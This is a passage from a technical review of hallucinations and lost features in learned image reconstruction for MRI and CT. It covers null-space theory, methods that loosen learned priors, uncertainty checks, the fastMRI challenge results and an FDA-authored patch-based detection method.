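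The proof compares the measurements of x and x + d, which differ by at most δ. Noise adds at most another δ. When the object is x, the method's input is therefore within 2δ of an input for which it returns x + d with an error of at most δ. Its output can differ by at most 2Lδ between these two inputs, so it is within 2Lδ + δ of x + d. For δ = 0.01 and L = 10, the reconstruction of x is within 0.21 of x + d and thus at least 0.79 from x, so it contains most of the detail d even though x lacks it.

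An extreme case is a network that ignores its input and always returns x + d. It is perfectly stable and has no error on x + d. Conversely, a stable method that is accurate on x removes most of d from x + d. This second case is more likely when d is a feature absent from the training data, because the training examples then resemble x.

Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated the insertion with a simulated MRI scanner that recorded 20 per cent of the frequencies. They trained a network to recover a brain image to which they had added two artificial details. One, a Mickey Mouse figure, lay in the null space, while the other had a large effect on the measurements. When the network reconstructed images that contained neither detail, it inserted only the Mickey Mouse figure. The researchers chose the details to illustrate the theorem, so the experiment does not indicate how often this happens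 in practice. But the null space is large enough to contain many such details. If a scanner records a quarter of the data for an image of 256 by 256 pixels, the null space has 49,152 dimensions.

Adding noise to the measurements during training gives only partial protection. Gottschling and colleagues compared three networks trained with no noise, a little noise and a lot of noise. The network trained without noise was the most accurate and the least stable, while the one trained with the most noise was the least accurate and the most stable. Iagaru and colleagues point out that such training does not protect against hallucinations, because a method that is too stable must also hallucinate.

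Another remedy is to enforce data consistency, which limits the damage. Iagaru and colleagues prove that if the noise is always below ε, a consistent method can only hallucinate details d with ‖Ad‖ ≤ 2ε. But they also prove that a consistent method must hallucinate some details if all its reconstructions from the same measurements are close together. These details can be almost half as large as the greatest distance between plausible signals that fit the data. A method that returns clearly different reconstructions avoids this conclusion but does not give a single answer.

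Gottschling and colleagues also argue that such failures are not rare events. If a method recovers both x and x + d, random noise will produce the false detail with a probability above zero. This result is weak because the probability may be tiny. Their proof that it can be close to one requires Gaussian noise whose mean already points from the measurements of x towards those of x + d. The theorems establish that the failures are possible, but their frequency has to be measured in experiments, including those in which researchers have observed instabilities in medical scans.

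### Measured and null-space parts of a reconstruction

To find out what a prior has added to an image, one can split the image into a part that the instrument measured and a part that it did not. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, do this with the pseudoinverse A⁺, which returns the smallest signal that fits the measurements as well as possible. For a linear A, every signal is the sum of

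x_meas = A⁺Ax and x_null = x − A⁺Ax

If a scanner records only some frequencies of an image, x_meas contains those frequencies and x_null contains the others. In the three-pixel problem, (2, 0, 1) splits into a measured part (1, 1, 1) and a null-space part (1, −1, 0).

The pseudoinverse greatly amplifies the noise in faintly measured details. Bhadra and colleagues therefore set a limit on the amplification and treat every direction that would exceed it as part of a generalised null space. For example, if a change of 1 in some direction changes the measurements by only 0.01, recovering it requires an amplification of 100, so with a limit of 50 that direction counts as unmeasured.

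The paper then defines two hallucination maps for a reconstruction x̂. The measurement-space map is x̂_meas − A⁺y, the difference between the measured part of the reconstruction and the estimate from the data alone. Anyone with the data can calculate it. The null-space map is x̂_null − x_null. Calculating it requires the true object, so it is useful for testing a method on known objects but not for checking a particular patient's scan.

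The null-space map can also miss an omission that an ordinary comparison with the true image would reveal. Bhadra and colleagues set the map to zero at every pixel where x̂_null is zero, so that a reconstruction made without a prior contains no hallucinations by definition. If the truth is (2, 0, 1), the wrong answer (0, 2, 1) has the map (−2, 2, 0). The answer (1, 1, 1) has a null-space part of zero, so its map is blank even though the feature is completely lost.

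In a test of the maps, Bhadra and colleagues trained a network on 2,500 MRI images of adult brains, using simulated measurements of a third of the frequencies. On new adult images, the network produced visibly fewer null-space hallucinations than total variation or a method based on an untrained network. On images of children with epilepsy, it lost this advantage and produced false structures. The children's images also came from different scanners, so the test does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar anatomy. The maps did help to separate the causes of false structures. One appeared in the adult reconstructions from all three methods but not in the null-space map, because errors in the simulated measurements, rather than the priors, had caused it.

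### When the set of real signals is small

Most of these collisions may not matter, because the lower bound applies only if both signals can occur. In the MRI example, most of the 49,152 null-space dimensions may correspond to patterns that no brain contains. Bhadra and colleagues note that noiseless recovery is unique if no two possible signals produce the same measurements, as with sparse signals under the restricted isometry property. Gottschling and colleagues accept that their theorems generally don't apply to methods designed for such a set. Denker and colleagues add that scientists usually design their instruments to capture the relevant information.

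The reply is sound when the set is known. A new feature, however, puts the true signal x* outside the set M that the training examples suggest. It is then not enough that the measurements distinguish the members of M from one another. They must also distinguish x* from every member of M that differs from it noticeably. With noise below ε, this means

‖A(x* − u)‖ ≥ 2ε for every such u in M

A feature can strongly affect the readings and still fail this condition. For example, brightening the first pixel of (0, 0, 1) by 2 raises the first reading from 0 to 2, so the instrument clearly detects a change. But brightening the first two pixels by 1 each, which is an ordinary change in the training data, would produce the same readings. The reconstruction therefore shows this familiar change instead of the real one.

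The reply works only if we know which new features can occur, in enough detail to calculate their measurements and compare them with those of every ordinary signal that might mimic them. This is sometimes possible. For example, researchers who know the likely size, position and contrast of a type of lesion can add simulated lesions to existing images and search for lesion-free images with nearly the same measurements, but the result covers only the lesions they thought to simulate.

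Examples alone can't establish how ambiguous a reading is. Iagaru and colleagues propose an algorithm that collects all the example signals that could have produced a given reading and calculates the largest distance between any two of them. This estimate rises towards the true ambiguity with enough suitable samples, but any finite sample gives only a lower bound. If a feature is missing from every example, the estimate may be close to zero while the true ambiguity is large.

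Even when the measurements distinguish all the signals, a trained method may fail to use that information. Gottschling and colleagues prove this for any finite training set and any stable method that is accurate on it. They construct new signals by adding two things to training images: a detail that barely affects the measurements and a small marker that always accompanies it. An algorithm designed around this rule can detect the marker and restore the detail, but the trained method returns approximately the original training image, without the detail. The construction is artificial, and the successful algorithm relies on noiseless measurements. But an unfamiliar disease could present the same difficulty if its visible signs are faint and nobody has yet linked them to the hidden ones.

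## Methods that let the data overrule the prior

A fixed prior can suppress an unfamiliar feature even when the instrument has recorded it. Several methods loosen the prior to prevent this, either before or during reconstruction. The measurements must then determine what the prior no longer constrains, so these methods tend to need more data than a method with a correct fixed prior.

### Widening the range

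One option is to let the answer leave the range of the generator. Dhar, Grover and Ermon (2018), in *Modeling Sparse Deviations for Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, return G(z) + ν instead of G(z), where the correction ν changes only a few pixels. Their method, Sparse-Gen, searches for the z and ν that minimise

‖ν‖₁ + λ‖A(G(z) + ν) − y‖²

The first term keeps the correction sparse, and λ weights the fit to the data. If the generator can output only zeros, the method reduces to Lasso. The correction may also be sparse in another basis, such as wavelets.

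Sparse-Gen needs about k + l random measurements, ignoring logarithms, where k is the number of generator inputs and l is the number of corrected pixels. With its logarithm, the l term is l log(n/l), where n is the total number of pixels. In a 784-pixel image of a digit, an unfamiliar stroke that covers 30 pixels therefore adds about 98 measurements, up to a constant factor, and one that covers 100 pixels adds about 206. In return, the generator's representation error no longer limits how small the total error can be. Dhar and colleagues prove that a good decoder exists, but not that gradient descent will find its answer, because the search over the generator inputs z is not convex.

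One test on unfamiliar images used a generator trained on handwritten digits to reconstruct characters from 50 alphabets. With 100 measurements, every method did poorly, and those with a generator tended to return digit-like shapes. With 200, Sparse-Gen came noticeably closer to the true characters. Reconstructions from the generator alone hardly improved as the number of measurements grew.

Another option is to remove the first stages of the generator. A generator builds an image in stages, each passing a list of numbers to the next. In *Generator Surgery for Compressed Sensing*, Smedemark-Margulies, Park and colleagues (2021) cut the first stages from a trained network and searched directly over the numbers those stages would have passed on. The remaining stages can still produce every image that the full generator can, so the representation error cannot rise. It usually falls a lot, because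 there are many more numbers to choose. In the three main networks they tested, there were between 67 and 83 per cent as many of these numbers as pixels.

After the cut, nobody knows which input values are plausible, so the network can no longer generate realistic images by itself. The theorem of Bora and colleagues also requires more measurements, in proportion to the larger number of inputs, although surgery helped in practice with far fewer.

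Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues trained their networks on faces and tested them on 100 everyday photographs. With about 0.16 measurements per pixel, one full generator hallucinated a face, while its cut version recovered the scene. But an untrained network, the Deep Decoder, did about as well as the cut generator. The cut generator may therefore retain mostly general information about how images look, and little that is specific to faces.

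Invertible generators can represent any image, so their representation error is zero by design. They have as many inputs as the image has pixels, and each image corresponds to exactly one input. As with diffusion models, the result then depends on the probabilities the network assigns. Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues note that the version Asim and colleagues published in 2020 took 11 minutes on a graphics processor to recover one image of 128 by 128 pixels.

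The tunable priors of Gunn and colleagues let the user choose the number of inputs after training. During training, the researchers switch off all inputs beyond the kth, choosing k at random each time, so that the early inputs carry the main structure and the later ones add detail. In a preliminary experiment with separate networks for 1,024-pixel images of digits, between 64 and 200 inputs worked best when there were few measurements, and the best number changed as measurements were added.

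Suppose a linear generator is used for denoising, the training signals vary by s along some direction, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Leaving out the direction adds s² to the average squared error, and keeping it adds σ², so keeping it reduces the error only if s exceeds σ. This rule discards unfamiliar features first. In the three-pixel problem with s = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, it drops the atom (1, −1, 0). The true signal has c = 1, so dropping the atom adds 1 to the squared error, whereas keeping it would have added 0.01. No setting of k lets the generator express signals that the full set of inputs cannot. The tunable priors are better at balancing detail against noise, but that is a different problem from recovering features absent from the training data.

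### Adapting the prior to the measurements

One can also change the prior during the reconstruction instead of widening it in advance. *Steerable Conditional Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Adaptation in Medical Image Reconstruction* (Barbano, Denker and colleagues, 2023) does this with a diffusion model and a single set of measurements. The method adds new weights to the trained network, equal in number to 0.5 to 2.5 per cent of the existing ones. At each denoising step, the network predicts a clean image, and the algorithm moves this prediction towards agreement with y. It then adjusts the new weights to reduce the remaining misfit ‖Ax̂ − y‖², makes a new prediction with them, and continues to the next noise level. The original weights stay fixed, which limits how closely the network can fit noise.

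In their most extreme test, a diffusion model trained only on synthetic images of ellipses had to reconstruct abdominal CT scans from 60 X-ray angles. Accuracy was measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a pixel-error score in which higher is better and a gain of 3 decibels (dB) means about half the squared error. An ordinary diffusion method scored 30.82 dB and the adapted one 33.98 dB. The ordinary method scored 39.55 dB with a prior trained on abdominal scans, so adaptation closed a little over a third of the gap.

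When the prior already matched the images, adaptation helped little or not at all. It raised the score on abdominal scans from 39.55 to 39.73 but lowered the score on ellipses from 36.91 to 36.02. It also took 48 seconds per image instead of 6. Barbano and colleagues tuned their settings on validation images whose true content they knew. A hospital would have no such images for the first case of an unfamiliar disease.

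The deep image prior, which Ulyanov and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses no training images. It starts from a network with random weights and a fixed random input, and adjusts all the weights until the output fits the measurements. The network's architecture makes some images easier to reach than others, and natural-looking structure tends to appear before noise. If fitting goes on too long, noise appears too, so the result depends on when the user stops. Barbano and colleagues stopped their version at its highest PSNR, which can't be computed without the true image, and they call the resulting score optimistic.

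With many objects of the same kind, one can learn a prior from the measurements themselves. *Image Reconstruction without Explicit Priors* (Gao, Leong and colleagues, 2023) fits one shared generator to a collection of corrupted measurements and gives each object its own distribution over the generator's inputs. The algorithm adjusts the generator and these distributions together so that the outputs fit the measurements, the inputs stay plausible, and the distributions stay as broad as the data allow. From 95 noisy photographs of one person's face, the method reached an average PSNR of 27.04, compared with 25.56 for the deep image prior and 26.88 for total variation at its better setting. The gain over total variation, a hand-designed prior, was very small. The method also assumes that the objects share a simple common structure, so a feature that only one of them has may still disappear.

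### What all the measurements leave open

None of these methods can learn about something that no measurement detects. Suppose a change v lies in the null space of all the forward operators A₁, …, A_N for N objects. Adding v to any of the objects does not change the data, so a learning algorithm with the same initial weights and random numbers returns the same generator and reconstructions whether or not the objects contain v. The same argument applies, with N = 1, to Sparse-Gen and to adaptation to a single scan.

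Adjusting a network's weights may still change the reconstruction in the null space, because the weights affect the whole image. An adjustment that removes false ellipses from the measured part may also remove them from the unmeasured part. This can be a good inference, but it depends on the network's architecture and earlier training, and it cannot be checked against the measurements.

Phase retrieval, which recovers an image from only the magnitudes of its frequency components, is an example. It is ambiguous because shifting an image or rotating it by 180 degrees leaves these magnitudes unchanged. Gao and colleagues trained a generator on 150 such measurements of handwritten eights. The results looked like eights but contained artefacts, which they attribute to these ambiguities. The artefacts did not appear with random measurements that lack the ambiguities. Measuring more eights in the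 same way would not have resolved the ambiguities, since they affect every measurement.

Using different instruments helps because one may detect a change that another misses. Suppose that in the three-pixel problem, one instrument measures x1 + x2 and x3 for half of the objects, and another measures x1 and x3 for the other half. Every change is then visible to at least one instrument. If the two groups come from the same population, the average of x1 − x2 can be calculated as twice the average of x1 minus the average of x1 + x2. But for an individual object measured only by the first instrument, x1 − x2 is still unmeasured and can only be guessed from the population average. Barbano and colleagues point out that methods for training diffusion models on corrupted data alone need many measurements under different acquisition settings, and that the forward operator must meet mathematical conditions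 that are often hard to satisfy in practice.

### Warning signs

A user who keeps the original prior can at least look for signs that it doesn't fit the case. *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (Kim and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) proposes reconstructing the same object from different random subsets of its measurements and checking how much the results differ.

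The three-pixel problem shows why this can work. The original dictionary requires the first two pixels to be equal, so it gives (1, 1, 1) from x1 + x2 = 2 and x3 = 1, but (2, 2, 1) from x1 = 2 and x3 = 1. The answers differ because the prior distorts the unfamiliar signal differently depending on which measurements are used. For a familiar signal such as (1, 1, 1), both subsets of measurements would give the right answer.

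Kim and Fridovich-Keil trained a prior only on images of the digit 0 and tested it on ten images of each digit, using simulated X-ray scans from 11, 22 or 33 angles. For every image, they made ten reconstructions and calculated the standard deviation at each pixel. On average, the standard deviation was lower for zeros than for the other digits, most clearly with 11 angles, where the reconstruction depends most on the prior. The unfamiliar digits also had larger reconstruction errors.

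This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers report averages for each digit, but no threshold or rates of missed detections and false alarms, so it is unclear how reliably the indicator would classify a single image. They also trained on only one digit, so some of the difference may come from the shape of a zero rather than its familiarity. Each of the ten reconstructions used a newly simulated scan. Doing the same for a real patient would mean dividing one scan into smaller subsets or taking more X-rays. The indicator can also raise a false alarm when a familiar image is unusually noisy.

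A related check holds back some measurements, reconstructs the object from the rest, and compares the predictions with the held-out values. In the three-pixel problem, the answer (1, 1, 1) predicts x1 = 1. If the held-out reading is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the prediction is off by ten standard deviations. This check is particularly useful for flexible methods such as the deep image prior, which can fit the noise in the measurements they use and so appear more consistent with the data than they should. They can't fit independent noise in the held-out readings. Holding back measurements leaves fewer for the first reconstruction, though the user can put them back afterwards.

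Posterior spread, the variation among samples from the posterior, is a much less dependable sign. With the narrow prior on the atom (1, −1, 0), where s = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, one reading of x1 left the estimate of c at about 0.01 instead of 1. The posterior standard deviation is also about 0.01, so the true value is about 100 standard deviations away. In this Gaussian case, the standard deviation does not depend on the reading, so it does not increase when the data contradict the prior, but the misfit to x1 would reveal the problem.

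None of the warning signs appears if x1 is never measured on its own. Suppose the true signal is (2, 0, 1) and the instrument takes a hundred readings each of x1 + x2 and x3. The reconstruction (1, 1, 1) fits them to within the noise, different subsets give nearly the same answer, and the predictions agree with held-out readings. The posterior is also narrow, because the readings determine the weights of the two familiar atoms very precisely and the prior keeps c near 0. Kim and Fridovich-Keil acknowledge that their indicator cannot detect an unfamiliar part of an image that doesn't contribute to the measurements. Comparing several networks does not solve this, since, as they note, networks trained on the same data can all fail together.

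Noise can hide the problem as well. If the instrument reads x1 with a noise of 1 instead of 0.1, the reading differs from the prediction by one standard deviation, and a difference at least that large happens by chance about a third of the time. With a broader prior, one with a standard deviation of 1 for c, and no reading of x1, the posterior standard deviation of c would also be 1, and the true value would lie well within the reported uncertainty.

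### Whether reported uncertainties can be trusted

The spread that a diffusion method reports can be wrong even if its prior is right, because practical solvers only approximate the posterior. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measure how far a solver's samples are from the posterior implied by the forward operator, the noise level and the learned prior. They use the posterior's score s(x), which is the sum of the gradient of the log-likelihood and the score of the prior. In one dimension, if x follows the posterior, the average of

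s(x) f(x) + f′(x)

is zero for any well-behaved function f. For a standard Gaussian, s(x) = −x, and choosing f(x) = x gives 1 − x². Samples with the correct variance of 1 average to zero, while samples with a variance of 0.25 average to 0.75 and so reveal that the solver is overconfident. The researchers' measure, a kernel Stein discrepancy, finds the largest such violation over a whole family of functions. Lower values are better.

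The first test used a problem with 16 unknowns, 14 measurements and a known posterior. The instrument did not observe two coordinates, whose values clustered around either (0, 0) or (3, 3), and some solvers failed to recover the less likely cluster. The solver RED-diff had an average error of 1.11, close to the 1.13 for exact posterior samples, but its discrepancy was 1.57, compared with 0.35 for the exact samples. On CT scans from 20 angles, the solver DPS had the highest PSNR, 31.52, but a discrepancy of 2,212, while DAPS had a PSNR of 28.23 and a discrepancy of 11. An accurate image is therefore not evidence that its reported uncertainty is right.

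However, the measure takes the learned prior as given. If the prior excludes tumours, a solver that samples its posterior perfectly has a discrepancy of zero and never shows a tumour. Qiu and colleagues also applied their prior, without adaptation, to scans of lung cancer patients from a different collection. PSNR fell for all five solvers, by between 1.8 and 6.7 decibels. They say the discrepancy is consistently larger on these scans, but their figures show an increase for only three of the five solvers. PSNR fell most for DPS, yet its discrepancy also fell slightly, to 2,109. Each figure comes from 50 samples for a single image, so the small changes may mean little.

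A more direct test is coverage, which checks whether the regions a method reports with 90 per cent confidence contain the truth in 90 per cent of cases. Zach, Haouchat and Unser (2025), in *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms*, built a benchmark for this from random signals for which Gibbs sampling can efficiently draw samples from the exact posterior. They can also replace the learned denoiser with a nearly exact one, which separates the solver's errors from those of the learned prior. They cite earlier work on images in which diffusion-based methods often reported too little uncertainty. They warn that tests with mixtures of a few Gaussians, the kind of prior in the simulation by Qiu and colleagues, can make solvers look better than they are, because such mixtures rarely produce extreme values.

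On this evidence, the uncertainties of diffusion solvers should not be trusted without a coverage test, and even a good result applies only to the population tested. Coverage is an average over cases, like the 97 per cent guarantee for posterior sampling, so it can be good even when a solver fails completely on a rare abnormality. Conformal prediction, which adjusts the size of the regions until they reach the desired coverage on a set of known cases, has the same limitation. Kim and Fridovich-Keil point out that it needs calibration cases from the new distribution, and these are often unavailable when an unfamiliar kind of image first appears.

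## Medical scans with abnormalities missing from the training data

Doctors often order a scan to find the kind of rare abnormality that good average coverage can hide. Much of the evidence on whether reconstructions preserve such abnormalities comes from MRI. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020) explain in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* that a scanner collects spatial frequencies line by line, at a rate limited by its hardware. The main way to shorten a scan is therefore to collect fewer lines, which is called accelerated MRI.

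### Why small lesions are the hard case

Most scanners receive the signal through several coils, each of which is most sensitive to nearby tissue. Lin and Heckel (2023), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, write the measurements of coil i as

yᵢ = M F Sᵢ x + noise

Sᵢ multiplies each pixel of the image x by the coil's sensitivity at that point. F is the Fourier transform, which turns the image into spatial frequencies, and the mask M keeps only the lines that the scanner collects. At fourfold acceleration, M keeps a quarter of the lines. Lin and Heckel's mask keeps all of the central 8 per cent of lines, which carry the low frequencies that describe broad shapes, but fewer than one in five of the outer lines, which describe fine detail.

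Using several coils partly makes up for the missing lines. If a scanner collects only every fourth line, the image folds over itself and each point mixes four pixels. Fifteen coils provide 15 differently weighted sums of those four pixels, which is enough to separate them in principle. But the coils' sensitivities overlap, so separating the pixels amplifies the noise. Many details of an accelerated scan are therefore measured weakly rather than not at all.

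A lesion may cover only a few pixels and look unlike most of what the training scans contain. In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) note that features of ten pixels or fewer often matter for diagnosis. The signal from such a small feature spreads over many frequencies, including those the scanner samples most sparsely.

Omitting a lesion from a reconstruction barely changes scores computed over the whole image. For example, if an image of 320 by 320 pixels has brightness between 0 and 1, a reconstruction with a PSNR of 30 dB has a mean squared error of 0.001, or a total squared error of 102.4 over 102,400 pixels. Completely omitting a lesion of 10 by 10 pixels, each 0.2 brighter than its surroundings, adds 100 × 0.2² = 4, which raises the total to about 106.4 and lowers the PSNR to 29.83 dB. Omitting a lesion that covers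 10 pixels with the same contrast lowers the PSNR by only 0.02 dB.

The structural similarity index (SSIM), another common score, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows and averages the results. A score of 1 means the images are identical. With windows of 7 by 7 pixels, only 256 of the roughly 100,000 windows touch the larger lesion. Even if the score in all of these windows fell from 0.95 to 0, the image's score would fall only to about 0.948.

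### Lost details and invented vessels

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) tested whether six networks for MRI and CT preserve small details. They added card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to images, simulated the measurements, and checked whether the additions were still visible after reconstruction. They also ran a compressed-sensing method on the same data to check that any failure came from the network, not the measurements.

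Ell 50, a CT network trained only on ellipses, lost every added detail. DAGAN, an MRI network that uses 20 per cent of the scan data, blurred them badly. Deep MRI, trained on heart scans, preserved them well from 25 per cent of the scan data, even though its training images contained no symbols or text. So a feature's absence from the training data was not enough to make a network lose it.

However, Deep MRI was very unstable in another kind of test. Antun and colleagues searched for a small change r to the image that changes the reconstruction the most, as measured by ‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖, where f is the network. A change too small to see produced false structures that a doctor could mistake for real ones. In a similar test of AUTOMAP, small disturbances to the measurements gradually erased a heart symbol from a brain image. Networks that were very stable in one kind of test tended to be very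 unstable in the other, which fits the accuracy-stability trade-off.

The 2020 fastMRI challenge tested reconstruction on real abnormalities. Its organisers, from Facebook's AI laboratory and New York University, released 6,405 brain scans and withheld the complete data for 894 others. Eight groups submitted 19 entries in three tracks: fourfold acceleration, eightfold acceleration, and fourfold acceleration on scanners from manufacturers not represented in the training data. The organisers chose the finalists by structural similarity (SSIM). Six radiologists then compared the finalists' reconstructions of 18 cases with the fully sampled originals and ranked the reconstructions by how well they showed the pathology.

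At fourfold acceleration, the radiologists sometimes saw no important difference between the finalists. At eightfold acceleration, several said that none of the images would be acceptable. In all three tracks, they noticed invented structures, including a false blood vessel that may have resulted from surgical staples. Some networks also turned an abnormality into a normal-looking structure, such as a vessel or a sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface). This error is particularly dangerous because a radiologist has no obvious reason to suspect it.

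The images with these errors had high SSIM scores. Yet in 16 of the 18 cases, the image with the highest SSIM also received the radiologists' best rating. SSIM was therefore useful for ranking methods, but not for checking whether a particular structure was real. The training scans came from clinical practice and included abnormal brains, so the challenge did not test what happens when the training data contain no abnormalities.

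*Addressing The False Negative Problem of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (Cheng, Calivá and colleagues, 2020) describes how networks also tend to miss rare small features in joints, such as tears in the knee cartilage called the meniscus. A related paper, *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (2020), proposes searching for small synthetic features that a network reconstructs poorly and training the network to recover them. A separate classifier checks whether real small features remain visible in the reconstructed knee images.

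### Whether learned methods are worse than classical ones

These studies do not establish that learning causes the failures. Darestani and colleagues compared trained networks with classical compressed sensing and with untrained networks similar to the deep image prior. They point out that Antun and colleagues had tailored their disturbances to the networks and then applied the same ones to the classical method. Darestani and colleagues instead searched for harmful disturbances separately for each method, using ten knee images, and found that every method was vulnerable. Disturbances tailored to the classical method damaged its images considerably but only mildly affected those from a trained network, the U-Net. The search may not have found the worst disturbance for each method, so the experiment doesn't show which method is the most stable.

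All the methods also lost a similar amount of accuracy when Darestani and colleagues applied them to knee scans from a different collection. The classical method uses no training images, but someone still has to choose its settings, and the best settings differ between collections. It did worse than the trained networks on small pathological features in real scans. So a hand-designed prior can also erase a lesion, for example by smoothing away weak detail.

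Networks remained a concern in later work. In *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022) used measurement noise and rotations to disturb the parts of the image that matter for diagnosis. Both a U-Net and the more sophisticated end-to-end VarNet were sensitive enough that diagnostic information could disappear.

A trained prior can nevertheless be useful for images unlike those it was trained on. In *Robust Compressed Sensing MRI with Deep Generative Priors* (2021), Ajil Jalal and colleagues trained a diffusion prior only on brain scans. *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* (2026), by Jia, Yuan and colleagues, cites this work as evidence that such a prior can reconstruct knees and abdomens. According to Jia and colleagues, mismatched priors can work because informative measurements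 can outweigh the prior, and because different kinds of images often have similar relations between neighbouring pixels. For example, some of what a prior learns about edges and smooth regions in brains also applies to knees.

That is encouraging for lesions, which also consist of edges and smooth regions, but a small lesion may be harder to recover than a healthy knee. A knee differs from a brain almost everywhere, so a brain-like image would fit the measurements poorly. A small lesion changes the measurements only slightly, so an image without it may fit them nearly as well.

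### Training only on scans without pathology

Lin and Heckel tested this case on fastMRI brain images. They used doctors' annotations to divide the images into 4,500 slices from scans labelled normal for the patient's age and 2,500 slices with an annotated pathology. They trained one set of networks on the normal slices alone and another on both groups, then compared their reconstructions of slices with pathologies at fourfold acceleration. They calculated SSIM only in the region that contained the pathology, to avoid the problem with image-wide scores.

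The two sets of networks did essentially equally well in all three designs that Lin and Heckel tried, on both small pathologies (up to 1 per cent of the image) and larger ones. For the VarNet, the average SSIM in regions with small pathologies was about 0.948 with either training set. Randomly selected examples looked almost the same. Both networks scored poorly on a minority of small pathologies. The network trained on pathologies was sometimes better than the other and sometimes worse.

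Lin and Heckel suggest that reconstruction networks mainly learn local patterns. A lesion absent from the training data may still consist of edges and textures that also occur in healthy tissue. The scanners, anatomy and image types were also the same in both groups, so this is a milder change than going from brains to knees.

This is the strongest evidence here that a network can recover abnormalities missing from its training data, but it has limits. In a 320-by-320-pixel image, 1 per cent is 1,024 pixels, so the "small" group can include lesions a hundred times larger than the ten-pixel features that Darestani and colleagues mention. The network may also do well on average but fail on a few rare types of abnormality. And high SSIM, even in a small region, does not mean that a radiologist would reach the same diagnosis from both images.

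The variety of the healthy training scans may also matter. In another experiment, Lin and Heckel trained a VarNet on 13 collections of scans and tested it on others, including a set of side-view brain scans. They measured the difference between images with LPIPS, a score based on the features that a neural network extracts, where lower is better. On the side-view scans, the score was 0.251 after training on fastMRI brains alone, 0.173 after training on all 13 collections, and 0.161 after training on the side-view scans themselves. Varied training thus achieved almost nine-tenths of the improvement that came from training on the side-view scans, but the 13 collections included other views from the same source. On a new type of brain image from a weak 0.3-tesla scanner, the corresponding scores were 0.273, 0.269 and 0.219, so varied training achieved less than a tenth of the improvement.

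The length of training also affects how well a network performs on unfamiliar images. When Lin and Heckel trained a U-Net on one type of brain scan, its performance on knee scans improved for about 15 passes through the data and then fell, while its performance on brain scans continued to rise slightly. Someone who tracked only the brain scans would have kept training past the best point for knees.

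### Unmeasured or untrained

Comparing networks trained on different data but given the same measurements can show whether training caused a lesion to be lost. If adding lesions to the training data allows a network to recover them, the measurements contained usable evidence and the original training data caused the loss. If networks trained with and without lesions both fail, as some did on the hardest small pathologies, the measurements are a more likely cause, although poor network design could have the same effect.

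Lin and Heckel varied the measurements while keeping training matched to the test, using a separate U-Net for each acceleration of the same type of knee scan. SSIM fell from 0.945 at twofold acceleration to 0.903 at fourfold, 0.867 at eightfold and 0.828 at sixteenfold. Each network had trained on the same anatomy and acceleration it was tested on, so a mismatch in training cannot explain the decline. On the same threefold measurements, a network trained for threefold acceleration scored 0.921 and one trained for sixteenfold scored 0.758, a difference due mostly to training.

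Often, however, a feature disappears because of the measurements and the prior together. Let x be a healthy image and x + d the same image with a lesion d. With a single coil and Gaussian noise, the measurements typically favour the true image x + d over x by a factor of about

exp(‖Ad‖² / 2σ²)

Suppose the lesion has 10 pixels, each 0.1 brighter than its surroundings, and σ is 0.05. Its squared size is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If the scanner records every frequency, ‖Ad‖² is also 0.1, and the factor is e²⁰, or almost 500 million. If an accelerated scan records only a quarter of the frequencies, and they contain a quarter of the lesion's squared size, the factor is e⁵, or about 150. A prior that makes the lesion 1,000 times less probable than healthy tissue would therefore suppress it in the accelerated scan but not in the full one. Better training or more measurements would recover the lesion.

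For the larger and brighter lesion in the earlier calculation, the accelerated scan favours the lesion over healthy tissue by a factor of e²⁰⁰, so almost any prior that allows the lesion would recover it. But a normal blood vessel v might produce nearly the same measurements as the lesion. If ‖A(d − v)‖² = 0.05, the factor in favour of the lesion over the vessel is only e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A prior that makes the vessel a million times more probable than the lesion would then return the vessel. Something similar may have happened in the fastMRI challenge when networks turned abnormalities into vessels, although most of those networks did not calculate probabilities explicitly.

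### Tests for hallucinated structures

Doctors have to guard against both missing and invented findings. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a systematic review, warns that too much smoothing can cause a false alarm by imitating a smudged appearance associated with cancer. Losing subtle findings near the edge of the prostate can lead a doctor to miss a cancer. The review adds that the risk of hallucination rises as scans get faster.

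Reader studies, in which doctors assess images, can test such consequences, but each covers only particular tasks. Hallucinations are hard to predict, so a study of one kind of lesion may miss them elsewhere. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026), Kc, Zeng and two colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration therefore propose searching for hallucinations automatically. The paper presents their own views, not FDA policy.

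The method, scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), compares small patches of a reconstruction with the same patches of a fully sampled reference. Let f₁ and f₂ be the two patches and f̂₁ and f̂₂ their Fourier transforms. For the ring of spatial frequencies at distance q from zero, their correlation is

FRC(q) = Σ f̂₁ f̂₂* / √(Σ|f̂₁|² · Σ|f̂₂|²)

where the sums run over the frequencies in the ring and * denotes the complex conjugate. At low frequencies, even a faulty patch usually agrees with the reference. At very high frequencies, noise makes almost any two patches disagree. The method therefore finds the frequency at which the correlation drops below a chosen level, such as 0.5 for CT, and flags the patch if this happens too early. To decide what is too early, the researchers use patches with known hallucinations and set the limit just above the highest frequency at which any of these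 fell below the level.

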